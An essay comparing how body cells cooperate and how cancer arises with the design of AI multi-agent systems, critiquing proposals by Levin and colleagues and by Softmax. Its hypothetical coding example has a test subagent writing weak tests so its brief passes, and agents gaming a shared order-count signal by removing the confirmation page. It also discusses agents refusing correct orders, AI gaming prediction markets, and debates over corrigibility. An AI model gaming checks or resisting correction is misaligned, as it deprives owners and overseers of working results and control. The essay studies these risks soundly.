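# Lessons from cellular cooperation for AI subagents and multi-agent systems

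## How cells cooperate and what an AI agent system is made of

An animal's body is made of cells whose distant ancestors lived, fed, moved and reproduced on their own. An AI agent system is made of running copies of AI models that can plan and carry out steps in software without a person approving each one. In both, the parts can act independently, so an action that benefits one part, or that looks correct given the little information that part has, may damage the whole. Natural selection has shaped how bodies handle this problem for more than a billion years. Engineers have been linking language models into groups for only a few years, and several researchers now suggest that they borrow the body's methods. How much they can borrow depends on what keeps cells cooperating and on what the parts of an agent system are.

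### From single cells to bodies

Multicellular life evolved from free-living cells many times. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) gives at least 25 separate origins. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* (2024) gives up to 45, and *Ancient reproductive modes and criteria of multicellularity* (2023) gives at least 50 among eukaryotes alone (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi). Much of the disagreement is about how to define multicellularity. A filament of identical cells that stayed attached after dividing counts as multicellular under a loose definition but only as a colony under a strict one.

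Complex bodies, with many cell types that signal to one another, are much rarer. Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, count at least seven origins: one in animals, two in fungi, one in land plants, and the others among green, red and brown algae. *1.63-billion-year-old multicellular eukaryotes from the Chuanlinggou Formation in North China* (2024) reports six to seven origins. In most of the simple groups, as Howe and colleagues point out, any cell can still leave and live by itself. An animal cell dies outside the body, and only a small fraction of an animal's cells could ever start a new body.

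In Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It* (2021), Athena Aktipis, who studies cooperation in both people and cells, describes some of the advantages cells gained by living together. Sharing nutrients let organisms grow larger, which helps against predators. Cells that no longer had to do everything could also specialize and build a stomach or a leg.

### Five kinds of cooperation and how cancer breaks them

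Aktipis and colleagues sort the cooperation inside a body into five kinds: cells limit their proliferation, die when they should, share resources, divide labour and maintain the environment between them. They treat cancer as a breakdown of this cooperation, or "cheating", which roughly means that a cell breaks the rules the others follow and multiplies faster as a result. The term describes an effect on reproduction and doesn't imply that the cell intends anything.

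Most cells in an adult body do not divide freely. Stem cells, their immediate descendants and cells in a few regenerating tissues, such as the liver, keep the capacity to divide. In other cells, several overlapping checks restrain division, and a cell that starts to divide when it shouldn't can trigger its own death or permanently stop dividing. A cell also normally needs growth signals from its neighbours before it can divide. Cancer cells evade the signals that stop growth, keep growth signals switched on, and lose the limit on how many times they can divide.

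Apoptosis is the orderly process by which a cell takes itself apart. It shapes organs in the embryo, matches the numbers of different cell types to one another, and removes obsolete tissue. In the adult, it removes infected or damaged cells. Cancer cells resist apoptosis, so they survive in places and conditions where a normal cell would die.

Division of labour depends on differentiation, the process by which a young cell becomes a nerve cell, a muscle cell or some other type. In a tumour, differentiation goes wrong, and the cells are immature or disorganized and do not do the tissue's job. Pathologists grade the severity of tumours by how much differentiation remains. Aktipis and colleagues therefore found it odd that the best-known list of cancer's features, the "hallmarks of cancer", did not include loss of differentiation at the time they wrote.

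In a large body, the inner cells cannot get enough oxygen and food by diffusion, so the body needs a transport system such as blood vessels, and cells have to limit how much they take from it. Tumours induce new vessels to grow and take more than their share. Healthy tissue also looks after the environment its cells share by clearing waste, recycling dead cells and maintaining the extracellular matrix, the mesh of proteins that holds cells in place. Cancer cells release enzymes that digest this mesh, which lets them invade neighbouring tissue. In a computer model that Aktipis and colleagues published in 2012, cells that consumed resources faster evolved a greater tendency to move, which suggests that resource depletion is one of the pressures behind the spread of tumours.

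To see how general the scheme is, Aktipis and colleagues reviewed reports of tumours and tumour-like growths across all the branches of complex multicellular life, including the fan-shaped crests that some cacti grow. Wherever such growths occurred, they found too many cells and disorganized or undifferentiated tissue. They found hoarded resources and damaged surroundings only in animals and plants, possibly because few people have looked elsewhere. The first result follows partly from the method, because the reviewers used abnormal proliferation and differentiation to identify cancer-like growths. They also inferred cheating from the tissue's appearance, and often could not tell whether a growth came from too much cell division or too little cell death.

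Large animals don't get more cancer than small ones, even though a body with more cells has more places for something to go wrong. The epidemiologist Richard Peto and his colleagues pointed out this puzzle in 1977. Aktipis and her colleagues later found in a database of zoo and veterinary records that large, long-lived species have essentially the same cancer rates as small, short-lived ones. They suggest that big bodies evolved stronger cancer suppression along with their size. If they are right, the number of parts does not by itself determine the amount of cheating.

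Not everyone thinks "cheating" is the best description. *The Elephant and the Spandrel* (2024) argues that one can equally well describe the same safeguards as maintenance that keeps body cells in working order. The biologist Michael Levin describes cancer as a cell's disconnection from the body's signals. Howe and colleagues distinguish cancer cells from ordinary cheats, such as the worker bee that lays her own eggs, because a cancer almost always dies with its host. They call cancer cells "short-sighted" cheats because selection among cells favours them for months or years, but the lineage ends before it can build up any complicated adaptation. The exceptions are a few cancers that pass between individuals in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams.

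### Hamilton's rule

A liver cell gives up any chance of founding a new organism. Natural selection spreads the genes that leave more copies of themselves, so it is not obvious how a gene for such restraint could ever spread. William Hamilton, a British evolutionary biologist, gave the answer in two papers of July 1964. As The Conversation's *Origins of altruism* summarizes it, a gene that costs its bearer offspring can still spread if it does enough for relatives that carry the same gene. In symbols, selection favours the costly act when

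*rb* > *c*

Here *b* is the fitness the recipient gains and *c* is the fitness the donor loses. A cell's fitness can be counted in surviving offspring. The relatedness between the two is *r*, which biologists measure against the average similarity of all the individuals that interact, a convention that *The Meaning of Death* sets out. Members of a clone therefore have *r* = 1, full siblings in a large, randomly mating population have *r* = 0.5, and two individuals no more alike than average have *r* = 0.

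Take a cell that gives up two offspring so that its neighbours can have three more between them: *c* = 2 and *b* = 3. If the cells are clones, then *rb* = 1 × 3 = 3, which is greater than 2. The gene behind the sacrifice loses two copies in one cell and gains three in others, and it spreads. If the cells are unrelated, *rb* = 0 × 3 = 0, which is less than 2. The neighbours still have their three extra offspring, but these carry the gene no more often than anyone else does, and the gene dies out. Raising *b* to 300 would change nothing. (For full siblings *rb* is 1.5, so the neighbours would have to gain more than four offspring before the sacrifice paid.)

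How a group forms matters because it affects whether its cells are related. *Multicellular group formation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* explains that cells that stay together after dividing are clones, while cells that come together from different places may be unrelated. The paper also cites the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which cooperates more with relatives. It secretes molecules that gather iron from its surroundings, which any nearby cell can then use, and it secretes more of these molecules among relatives.

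Cooperation can break down among clones too. Suppose that each cell in a clone of a thousand gives up 2 to provide the benefit of 3, spread evenly over the other 999. Every cell receives 3, gives up 2 and comes out 1 ahead. Now a mutation stops one cell from making the sacrifice. That cell still receives 3 but gives up nothing, so its descendants multiply faster than the rest. If they take over completely, no cell gives anything and the gain falls to zero. Although the mutant is otherwise genetically identical to its neighbours, Howe and colleagues stress that the *r* that counts is relatedness at the gene that controls the trait, which is 0 for a brand-new mutation. They point to chronic lung infections, in which *Pseudomonas* mutants that have stopped secreting the iron-gathering molecules spread among the cells that still do. Most animals contain the problem in part by starting each new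 body from a single cell, a stage known as a bottleneck.

The numbers above are based on the assumption that costs and benefits simply add together. Biologists agree that the rule works in that case, according to *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025), but they have argued for decades about other cases. If two cells must both secrete an enzyme before either can feed, the benefit of one cell's secretion depends on what the other does, so no single value of *b* can describe it. Van Veelen derives a family of longer rules for such cases, which includes the familiar rule as a special case. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (2025), a commentary on his paper, argues that simple linear models do not capture real cooperation. The short rule is best used to show the direction of relatedness's effect, because it will not give reliable quantities for a real tissue.

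### The parts of an AI agent system

A large language model is a program that produces text, one small piece at a time, based on the text before it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. A company can run thousands of copies, called instances, at once from the same weights. Instances of one model differ in their context, which is the text each one works from: its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the results of its actions. Context has a maximum size. One instance has no access to another's context unless software passes the text across.

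By itself, an instance only outputs text, but it can use tools by outputting a request to search the web, open a file or run a program. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), by Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop on its own. The agent uses the result of each step to choose the next, until it determines that the task is complete.

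An agent can also start other agents, called subagents. The agent that starts them, divides up the task and combines their results is called the orchestrator. In Anthropic's research system, the orchestrator ran on Claude Opus 4 and the subagents on Claude Sonnet 4, so they did not all share the same weights. This system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on a test that Anthropic built and ran itself. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. On a separate public test of finding obscure information, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the advantage may therefore come from using more computation rather than from cooperation.

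Other arrangements have no orchestrator. In an ensemble, several models answer the same question, or one model answers it several times, and the answers are combined, for example by majority vote. The members don't need to communicate with each other. "Swarm" is a looser term that most often means many agents that work in parallel and adjust to one another's output, with little or no central assignment of tasks.

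Hamilton's rule concerns copies of genes in the next generation, and a subagent that finishes its task and stops has no offspring. The rule therefore doesn't apply to instances of the same model, even if we treat their weights as a genome and set *r* = 1. If shared weights make agents cooperate, they must do so through some other mechanism.

### A coding task for five subagents

Suppose a small company's online shop stores one delivery address per customer, and the owner asks a coding agent to let customers save several. The owner is the principal, the person the whole group should act for. The agent that receives the request becomes the orchestrator. It reads the shop's code, draws up a plan and starts five subagents, all instances of one model.

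| Subagent | Task | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Migration | Restructure the database and move the existing addresses | Edit database files, run them on a test copy |
| Checkout | Change the checkout page so that customers can choose an address | Edit the shop's program code |
| Test | Write automatic checks that old and new orders go through | Edit and run test files |
| Security | Look for ways in which one customer could see another's addresses | Read the code |
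| Documentation | Compare the help pages with the new behaviour and list corrections | Read and search files |

The shop is invented, but its set-up is common. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a guide to the company's coding tool, describes a subagent as an isolated instance that starts without the main conversation's history and returns only its result. The guide's examples of specialists include a security reviewer and a test writer, and Anthropic lets users give each one its own instructions, permissions and, if they wish, model. Anthropic's published instructions for programmers include a database-migration specialist and a documentation reviewer that can read and search but not edit.

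The orchestrator writes a brief for each subagent. Drawing on its own early failures, Anthropic recommends that each brief contain an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. When the orchestrator asked only for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic wrote in June 2025, about the models of the time, that this arrangement works less well for coding than for research, because the parts of a coding task depend on one another. In its system, the subagents could not coordinate among themselves, and the orchestrator could not redirect them once they had started.

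Suppose the shop's migration subagent names the new database field `address_id`, while the checkout subagent writes code that looks for `delivery_address`. Both have completed their briefs, but no customer can place an order. A fuller brief, or one message between the two subagents, would have prevented the mismatch. The test subagent could cause a different kind of problem, because its brief counts as complete when every test passes, even if the tests are too weak to detect the mismatch. More information would not necessarily improve the tests, because the subagent can complete its brief without giving the owner a working shop.

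## Proposals that take the body as a model for AI collectives

In the example of the online shop, two subagents broke the checkout page because neither knew what name the other had given a database field. Tufts University biologist Michael Levin thinks cancer begins in a similar way, when a cell is cut off from the signals that coordinate the tissue around it. He and his co-authors propose to align AI systems by connecting agents through better signals. Softmax, a San Francisco company, has a more ambitious plan based on the same biology. It wants AI agents to adopt the good of their group as a goal of their own.

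These proposals come from people with ties to one another. *From Cancer to AI Alignment* (Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin, 2026) acknowledges comments on a draft from Emmett Shear, co-founder of Softmax, and Softmax lists Levin as a collaborator. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) discloses that Astonishing Labs, a company that hopes to work on biologically inspired AI, sponsors research in Levin's laboratory. Agreement among the proposals is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers would be.

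### Goals of different sizes

Levin compares agents by the size of the goals they can pursue. A goal, in his sense, is any state that a system works to restore after a disturbance. It requires no awareness, so even a thermostat has one. A system's cognitive light cone is the size, in space and time, of the largest goal it can pursue. (Physicists use "light cone" for the region an event can affect.) Pezzulo and Levin put a bacterium, which tracks the sugar concentration around it, near the bottom of the range. A person can store sugar for a cake, or work to stabilize world food prices over the coming century. A honey bee navigates over long distances but looks only a short way ahead in time. The cone measures what a system can control rather than what it can perceive. Lyons and colleagues point out that someone may see and feel a tumour without being able to cure it.

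A single cell's goals concern things like its own acidity and food supply, but a group of cells can have much larger goals. When an axolotl, a kind of salamander, loses part of a leg, its cells rebuild the missing part, wherever the cut was, and then stop. No single cell holds a plan of the leg. Levin attributes much of the coordination to bioelectricity. Every cell keeps a voltage across its membrane, and small channels between neighbouring cells, called gap junctions, let these voltages influence one another. On his account, the pattern of voltages across a tissue stores the target shape, and the cells work to reduce the difference between that shape and the current one.

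A mutation or lasting stress can cut a cell off from this network. According to Lyons and colleagues, the cell then falls back on what its single-celled ancestors did, mostly feeding, moving and multiplying. It treats the rest of the body as surroundings where it can take food and dump waste. They argue that this cancer cell is no more selfish than any other, because every cell looks after itself and the cancer cell has a smaller "self" to look after.

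Michael Timothy Bennett had already linked this account of cancer with AI alignment, and Lyons and colleagues also connect the two through economics. Economists use "externality" for an effect that falls on someone who never agreed to it. Suppose Alice gets $10 worth of pleasure from noisy parties, while her neighbour Bob loses $20 worth of sleep. Bob can pay her $15 to stop, which leaves each of them $5 better off. If the parties are worth $20 to Alice and the sleep only $10 to Bob, he won't offer enough, and a perfectly rational Bob has in effect chosen to live with the noise. Lyons and colleagues conclude that economics cannot define an externality while it assumes perfectly rational agents. They define it instead as an event that matters to an agent's goals but lies outside that agent's cognitive light cone. Their conclusion about economics is open to dispute, since textbooks do define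 externalities, usually as one party's direct effect on another's welfare, but the proposal for AI does not depend on that conclusion.

The proposal is to have each agent's effects reflected in signals that the other agents and the system as a whole respond to, so that nobody would have to instil the right values in each agent. Lyons and colleagues even call it meaningless to ask whether a single agent is aligned in isolation. They also treat misalignment as reciprocal. Stopping the parties helps Bob but harms Alice. Similarly, a conflict between people and AI systems might be easier to resolve by changing human institutions than by changing the AI.

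The weak point is that we can infer little from a goal's size about whether it is harmless. An AI system with a hundred-year plan for the whole planet would have an enormous light cone, yet Lyons and colleagues themselves list plans that exceed what humanity can predict and regulate as one of the new risks from AI. Pezzulo and Levin treat the range of beings that an agent cares about as a separate dimension of the cone, and they note that the dimensions need not grow together. For example, a livestock farmer closely regulates his animals' feeding, health and breeding, so their lives fall well within his light cone, but he still sends them to slaughter.

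The definition also doesn't distinguish between two failures that need different repairs. If the migration subagent takes no account of the harm it does to the checkout page, widening its concerns would address the failure. If the orchestrator has no way to detect and correct that harm, it needs better monitoring, which could work without changing the subagent.

### How a shared signal could hold a group together

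According to Lyons and colleagues, any collective of self-interested parts has a knowledge problem and an incentive problem. Each part doesn't know what difficulties the others are having, and would have no reason to help even if it did. They argue that bodies and markets solve both problems through stress sharing, memory anonymization and credit assignment.

"Stress" here means the distance between a system's present state and its goal. A cell that is far from its proper place or condition has high stress and keeps changing its behaviour until the stress falls. If its stress signal leaks to neighbouring cells, their stress rises and they change their behaviour too. They stop only when the first cell has solved its problem. Lyons and colleagues compare this with someone replacing a mouldy loaf of bread. The purchase raises the price a little, so other shoppers buy slightly less and more bread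 is left for the person who needed it.

This works only if the neighbours react to the signal as they would to trouble of their own, and memory anonymization makes that possible. An electrical or chemical change from a neighbouring cell carries no label, so the receiving cell cannot distinguish it from a change that began inside. Likewise, the other shoppers notice only that bread costs more than they expected, without feeling the first buyer's hunger.

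Credit assignment is the same process, but with signals of success instead of distress. A rat can learn to press a lever for food even though the cells that press the lever don't digest it, so something has to carry the reward back to them. On this account, cells in the body do this by passing on signals of success. In the bread market, the baker's profit serves this purpose.

In the online shop, an engineer could imitate all three. Suppose the software places a trial order on the combined code every few minutes and shows all five subagents the failure rate. Under each brief, the task is unfinished while that rate is above zero. When the migration subagent gives the database field a name that the checkout code doesn't recognize, the failure rate jumps to 100%, and neither subagent can stop. One of them changes the name, the rate falls, and the software credits that subagent.

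The set-up would probably catch the mismatch, but both subagents would see the same unlabelled number, so both may act on it. If the migration subagent renames its field `delivery_address` just as the checkout subagent switches to `address_id`, the orders fail again because the two names have been swapped. An ordinary error message would help them more, since it gives the file and the missing name. Programmers go to some lengths to record where a fault came from, and an anonymous signal would discard that record.

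A deeper difference is that ions flowing through a gap junction change the next cell's voltage directly, while a message to a language model only adds text to its context. What the model does with that text depends on its weights and its other instructions. Sharing a signal therefore solves the knowledge problem for subagents, but it solves the incentive problem only if they already treat the number as something to bring down. That disposition has to come from training or from the brief, so what each agent values still matters.

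Prices also discourage exaggeration in a way that messages don't, because a shopper who pushes up the price of bread has to pay it. A subagent loses almost nothing by reporting an emergency, so engineers could give each one a budget for such reports. Payment introduces its own bias, though, since a hungry person without money doesn't affect the price of bread.

Lyons and colleagues would also use markets to find out what AI systems need from people. They draw on the economist Scott Sumner's proposal for a futures market in a country's total spending, in which the central bank adjusts its policy until the contracts trade at the target. Traders who act on false beliefs lose money, so the price tends to reveal what they really expect. In a similar market, which Lyons and colleagues call an "alignment compiler", AI systems would trade on outcomes that people want, and the trades would show (or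 even trigger) the human actions that make those outcomes more likely. Such prices are reliable only as long as the traders cannot easily bring about the events they bet on, and a very capable AI system might find it easier to cause an outcome than to predict it.

### Virtual governors and Arrow's theorem

Shared signals do not explain what the parts of a decentralized system are aligned to if no part holds the overall goal. *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* (2026), a preprint from the same line of research, proposes that they are aligned to a "virtual governor", an objective that exists only in the signalling relationships between them.

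The name comes from electrical power grids. When people use more electricity than the power stations supply, the frequency of the grid falls below its normal value (50 hertz in Europe). Each generator produces more when the frequency falls and less when it rises. No generator has information about total demand, yet together they match it, so the grid behaves as though a single controller were holding the frequency steady.

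This idea is attractive in practice because changing the signals can change what the whole system does without changing the parts. A pollution tax, for example, leads firms that care only about profit to pollute less. The preprint also claims that changing the signals is the only way to align decentralized parts that do not represent the system's goal. This is nearly true by definition, since such parts cannot correct a fault in the whole unless some information about the fault reaches them. The claim does not cover the shop's subagents, because their orchestrator has an explicit plan and states part of it in each brief. It would apply better to a swarm without an orchestrator, or to a market in which agents belonging to many owners trade.

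The preprint also cites in support a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. As the preprint summarizes it, the only rule that guarantees a rational collective preference is one that behaves as if a single ordering, a "dictator", determined the result. The preprint describes the virtual governor as a distributed dictator of this kind.

Arrow's theorem says something narrower. It concerns rules that take every member's ranking of three or more options and produce one ranking for the group. Suppose we want such a rule to meet these conditions:

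- It accepts any combination of individual rankings and always returns a consistent group ranking.
- If every member prefers *x* to *y*, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of *x* against *y* depends only on how the members rank those two options.

Arrow proved that, in any finite group of two or more, a rule meets all of these conditions only if one particular member is a dictator, meaning that whenever that member prefers *x* to *y*, so does the group, whatever the others want.

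Arrow's proof cannot establish that a virtual governor exists. The dictator in Arrow's theorem is a member of the group, whereas a virtual governor is not, and according to the preprint its goal belongs to none of the parts. The theorem also assumes that each member ranks the options, and no cell ranks possible body shapes. Any group with a consistent ranking does behave as if it followed a single ranking, but that is obvious without a theorem.

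Groups can also rank options consistently without a dictator if they give up one of the conditions. Suppose the five subagents choose among three database designs, A, B and C, by giving two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Three subagents rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Design A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C gets 2, so B wins even though a majority prefers A. The last two subagents then decide that C is the worst design and change their ranking to B, A, C. Design A rises to 8 points, B stays at 7, and A wins. Each of the five was overruled once on A versus B, so none of them is a dictator. However, the group reversed its ranking of A and B although no member changed its mind about those two.

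That trade-off matters to anyone who designs a voting procedure for agents, but it does not support the idea of virtual governors. The power-grid example supports it better, though even there the governor's goal is only as good as the signal. If the shop's shared signal were the number of completed orders, the subagents could raise it by removing the page on which customers confirm a purchase. They would then be perfectly aligned to the virtual governor while harming the owner. The preprint concedes that the objective that emerges may match no person's goals, and that researchers do not yet know how to predict it.

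### Organic alignment and its critics

Softmax wants agents that care about the group directly. Core Memory's *Emmett Shear Is Back With Softmax* described it at its launch as a ten-person start-up that Shear had set up with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. Shear had previously founded the streaming site Twitch and served as interim chief executive of OpenAI. *Align to flourish*, Softmax's mission statement of April 2025, says that "organic alignment" occurs when individuals who depend on one another take on the shared goal of making the whole group flourish. Liver and muscle cells do very different things from day to day, but on this view they share the deeper goal of keeping the organism well.

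The statement contrasts this with "hierarchical alignment", in which an AI system obeys a person or follows a set of rules. Obedience works until the person or the rules are wrong. A more capable system will more often be right when its superior is mistaken, so hierarchical alignment works best on weak systems, where people need it least. Suppose the shop's orchestrator mistakenly tells the migration subagent to delete the old addresses before copying them. A subagent that only obeys will delete them, but one that cares about the shop will refuse. For this reason, Shear wants AI that can say no to harmful requests, as he explains in a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares*. But such a subagent can also refuse when the orchestrator is right, and the owner may have no easy way to tell the two cases apart.

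Softmax plans to reach this goal through simulation. It trains many agents together in simple game-like worlds by reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen the behaviour that led to them. It first aims to form small groups whose members learn to align with one another. Each successful group would then act as a larger agent, those larger agents would learn to align in turn, and the process would repeat until the agents could join with people. The mission statement describes this programme but reports no results. "Origins of Trust", an October 2026 essay by Bloomin and Shear listed in Softmax's *Essays and research*, starts from the claim that every alignment plan ends with AI systems that people trust, and distinguishes two theories of where that trust comes from.

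Biology supports the plan less than the mission statement suggests. An animal's cells are a clone from the start and do not assemble from separate lives, whereas Softmax describes cells that learn to come together and find their roles. The fact that evolution favored this kind of alignment is also weak evidence that it is the best kind, as one critic of Softmax has argued, because evolution has no designer who could have tried the top-down alternative.

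In an exchange on Twitter, Shear said that organic alignment fails like cancer and hierarchical alignment fails like a coup. In a hierarchy, the wrong person or program can seize control, and the obedient parts will follow. In an organically aligned group, each agent has to keep aligning itself for as long as it runs, and it can make a mistake at any step. Shear thinks this risk is offset because greater intelligence helps the agents stay aligned, as long as they remain within a "shared attractor basin", a range of states from which they tend to drift back towards cooperation.

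His questioner asked whether that stability depends on attack not being much easier than defence. Shear replied that bodies need cells that generally try to stay aligned and are good at it, and an immune system that steps in when they fail. He added that endless growth is a form of cancer, so an AI that tries to take control of everything has already become cancerous. The questioner answered that if attackers have a large enough advantage, such a defence gives only a false sense of security.

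If organic alignment needs an immune system, as Shear's reply concedes, then caring agents are not enough, and someone has to decide which agents the immune system should attack. Natural selection settled that for animals over hundreds of millions of years, but in a group of AI agents, people would have to decide or delegate the decision to other agents, and either option would bring back hierarchy.

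Other readers objected in the discussion of *Alignment first, intelligence later*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One wanted AI systems that follow a written specification and are "corrigible", meaning that they let people correct them or switch them off. A defender of the approach agreed that it could never produce an AI that matches a fixed specification, and said this was intentional. The defender argued that any specification is a simplified model of what is good and will fail in situations far enough from those its writers had in mind. Perfect obedience would be no safer, the defender added, because people sometimes give bad orders. On this view, the only stable outcome is an AI that chooses to care about the human civilization it belongs to. The objector agreed that an AI should endorse its own values on reflection, but saw no reason why it could not also be corrigible and follow a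 specification.

Another commenter pointed out that human societies align organically too, and that the process has produced Stalin and Mao. The same commenter worried that organically aligned AI agents might come to regard humans as parasites on the greater whole, and had found no answer to either point in Softmax's writing. I would not dismiss the worry about parasites, because a body kills cells that no longer serve it and can flourish despite the death of almost any one of them. A shared goal of group flourishing does not by itself protect any particular member, or determine who counts as a member. Lyons and colleagues see the danger and say they do not want to merge people's memories or erase their identities.

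### Two accounts of cancer and two remedies

Aktipis, Howe and their colleagues explain cancer as cheating that selection among cells favours, so the body has to detect cheating cells and stop or kill them. Levin attributes cancer to a fault in the connection between the cell and the tissue. On his account, the cell itself may still be capable of normal behaviour, so doctors should try to restore the signalling between them.

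The main experiments supporting reconnection come from Levin's own laboratory. In 2013, Brook Chernet and Levin reported that giving frog embryos cancer-causing genes produced tumour-like growths in the tadpoles. The cells at those sites had an abnormal voltage even before the growths were visible. When the researchers added ion channels that brought the voltage back towards normal, fewer growths formed. In 2016, Chernet, Levin and two colleagues used light to control the voltage, which prevented some growths and shrank others.

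These results show that a cell's electrical state affects whether a cancer-causing gene produces a growth. But the treatment only reduced the number of growths, and tadpole growths differ greatly from human tumours. The researchers used cancer-causing genes to start the growths, so the experiments do not show that disconnection alone can cause them. A change in voltage also affects many processes in a cell, including which genes are active, and could slow cell division without reconnecting the cell to any body-wide plan. Lyons and colleagues do cite evidence that physical barriers between cells can promote tumours with no prior genetic change. This is a more direct test of disconnection, although a barrier may also irritate the tissue and block chemical signals.

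Work on flatworms better supports the idea that an electrical network can store a lasting plan. *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* describes experiments in which researchers cut up the worms and treated the pieces with compounds that disturb their electrical networks. Some pieces grew into worms with two heads. When the researchers cut these worms again, without further treatment, the pieces again grew two heads. Some other worms looked normal, but their pieces could grow either one head or two at each new cut. The genome stayed the same throughout. These results are striking evidence about body shape, but they don't explain why tumours grow.

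The two accounts of cancer are largely compatible. Lyons and colleagues accept that a mutation can cause the disconnection. Moreddu and Levin (2025), in *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence*, describe how mutation creates variety among tumour cells and how treatment then selects the cells that survive it. The virtual-governor preprint also describes cells that leave the body's regime when resources are short and set up their own, which sounds more like cheating than like a lost signal. Disconnection may explain why a cell starts to multiply, and selection explains why its descendants become harder to stop. If so, reconnection alone will favour any cells that can no longer receive the restored signal. They will keep multiplying while the others stop, and will eventually make up most of the tumour.

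For AI agents, the right remedy depends on why an agent did harm. The mismatch over the database field was a case of lost connection, but the weak tests were not. Telling the test subagent more about the checkout page might help it avoid the tests most likely to fail, so it needs a different brief or another agent to check its work. An engineer who assumes that every failure has the same cause will either overlook cheating or spend effort on surveillance where a clearer message would have been enough.

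### The analogy as an argument in four steps

All of these proposals move from bodies to AI, and the move has the same form each time:

1. A certain mechanism solves a certain problem in bodies.
2. Groups of AI agents have the same problem.
3. The conditions that make the mechanism work in bodies also hold in groups of AI agents.
4. Therefore the mechanism should solve, or at least reduce, the problem in groups of AI agents.

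Experiments on living tissue could refute step 1. If cells with blocked gap junctions formed no more tumours than others, or if normal voltage reduced tumours equally well in cells without contact with their neighbours, then shared electrical signals would not be what keeps cells cooperating.

Moreddu and Levin cast doubt on step 2 when they wrote in March 2025 that robots and computers cannot undergo anything like cancer, because their parts are passive and have no significant agendas of their own. They regard this as a limitation and suggest that engineers borrow some of cancer's abilities. Their description fits transistors better than subagents, which choose their own steps, though a subagent's agenda normally ends with its task. Comparing a group with a single agent would help settle the matter. If one agent, given the whole job and the same amount of computation, made the same mistakes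 as often as the group, the cause would lie in the model or the instructions rather than in the relations among the agents.

I expect most of the biological mechanisms to run into trouble at step 3. Stress sharing requires that the receiver respond to a signal as if the trouble were its own, that the sender cannot easily fake the signal, and that the signal track what matters to the whole. If subagents read about a neighbour's failure and still went on to finish their own briefs, that would show the first condition does not hold. If a mechanism fails at this step, biology no longer supports the conclusion, which might still be true for other reasons. Engineers could supply a missing condition themselves, for example by training agents to respond to the signal, but the evidence that the mechanism works would then have to come from tests of the trained agents.

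Those tests can also address step 4 directly. Researchers would run the same agents on the same tasks with and without the shared signal, holding computation constant so that the effect of extra messages is not mistaken for better cooperation. Some tasks would have to let an agent gain by acting against the group's interests, because tasks without that conflict test only whether agents can coordinate.

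## Shared genomes, single-cell bottlenecks and shared model weights

Copies of a language model start with identical weights, much as the cells of an animal start with identical genes. Whether this gives the copies the same protection that keeps cells cooperating depends on what a shared genome does for a body, and on how animals keep their cells genetically alike despite constant mutation.

### What passing through one cell achieves

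A human body begins as one fertilized egg, so at first its cells are all clones. A gene that makes a cell give up its own reproduction for the body therefore benefits exact copies of itself. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* points out that the cells become less genetically alike as the body grows, because mutations accumulate over many rounds of cell division. A mutation that lets a cell multiply at the body's expense can then spread until the body dies.

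Suppose a tenth of the cells in a simple animal carry such a mutation. If the animal reproduces by releasing single cells at random, one offspring in ten grows from a mutant cell and consists entirely of mutants, while the rest contain none. The all-mutant offspring has no cooperative cells to exploit, so it does badly, and the mutation tends to disappear with it. If the animal instead breaks off clumps of a hundred cells, almost every clump contains around ten mutants. The offspring are then about equally impaired, so selection among them can do little to remove the mutation, and the mutants inside each one keep multiplying.

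A little statistics makes the difference exact. Write *p* for the share of mutant cells. Across all the founding cells, the variance of the trait is *p*(1 − *p*), here 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. When each new body starts from *n* randomly chosen cells, the part of that variance that lies between bodies is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With *n* = 1 it is the whole 0.09. With *n* = 100 it is 0.0009, and the other 99% of the variance lies within bodies, where selection favours the cheats. (Neighbouring cells in a real clump often share a recent ancestor, so the share between bodies would be higher than 1%.)

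A mutation can pass through a bottleneck into the next generation, as in a human example from Howe and colleagues. Some mutations make the stem cells that produce sperm divide faster, so a growing share of a man's sperm carries them as he ages. A child conceived from such a sperm has the mutation in every cell. The same response to growth signals that helped the stem cell then disrupts the child's development. The bottleneck has separated the mutation from normal cells and exposed it to selection among whole bodies.

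### Bodies that assemble from separate cells

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* forms its body by gathering separate cells rather than growing from a single one. When food runs out, the amoebae crawl together into a slug, which then turns into a stalk with spores on top. The stalk cells die, and the spores disperse. Howe and colleagues give the average relatedness of cells that gather in the wild as 0.98, which is high enough for natural selection to favor the stalk cells' sacrifice. But some slugs could still contain a mix of strains, and in a mixed slug a strain gains if it produces more than its share of the spores.

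Biologists have found strains that cheat in this way. When experiments made selection act within groups, strains that contributed little to the stalk became more common. In nature, competition among groups holds them back. The amoebae also partly sort themselves genetically, which limits mixing between strains. Mixing also has an advantage, because a slug made of several strains is larger and can travel further than the separate slugs those strains would form.

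*Dictyostelium* cells can still live alone. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* reports that obligate multicellularity, in which cells can no longer survive and reproduce on their own, has evolved only in groups that form by cell division. This pattern fits the theory, but the evidence comes from a few lineages that also differ in other ways.

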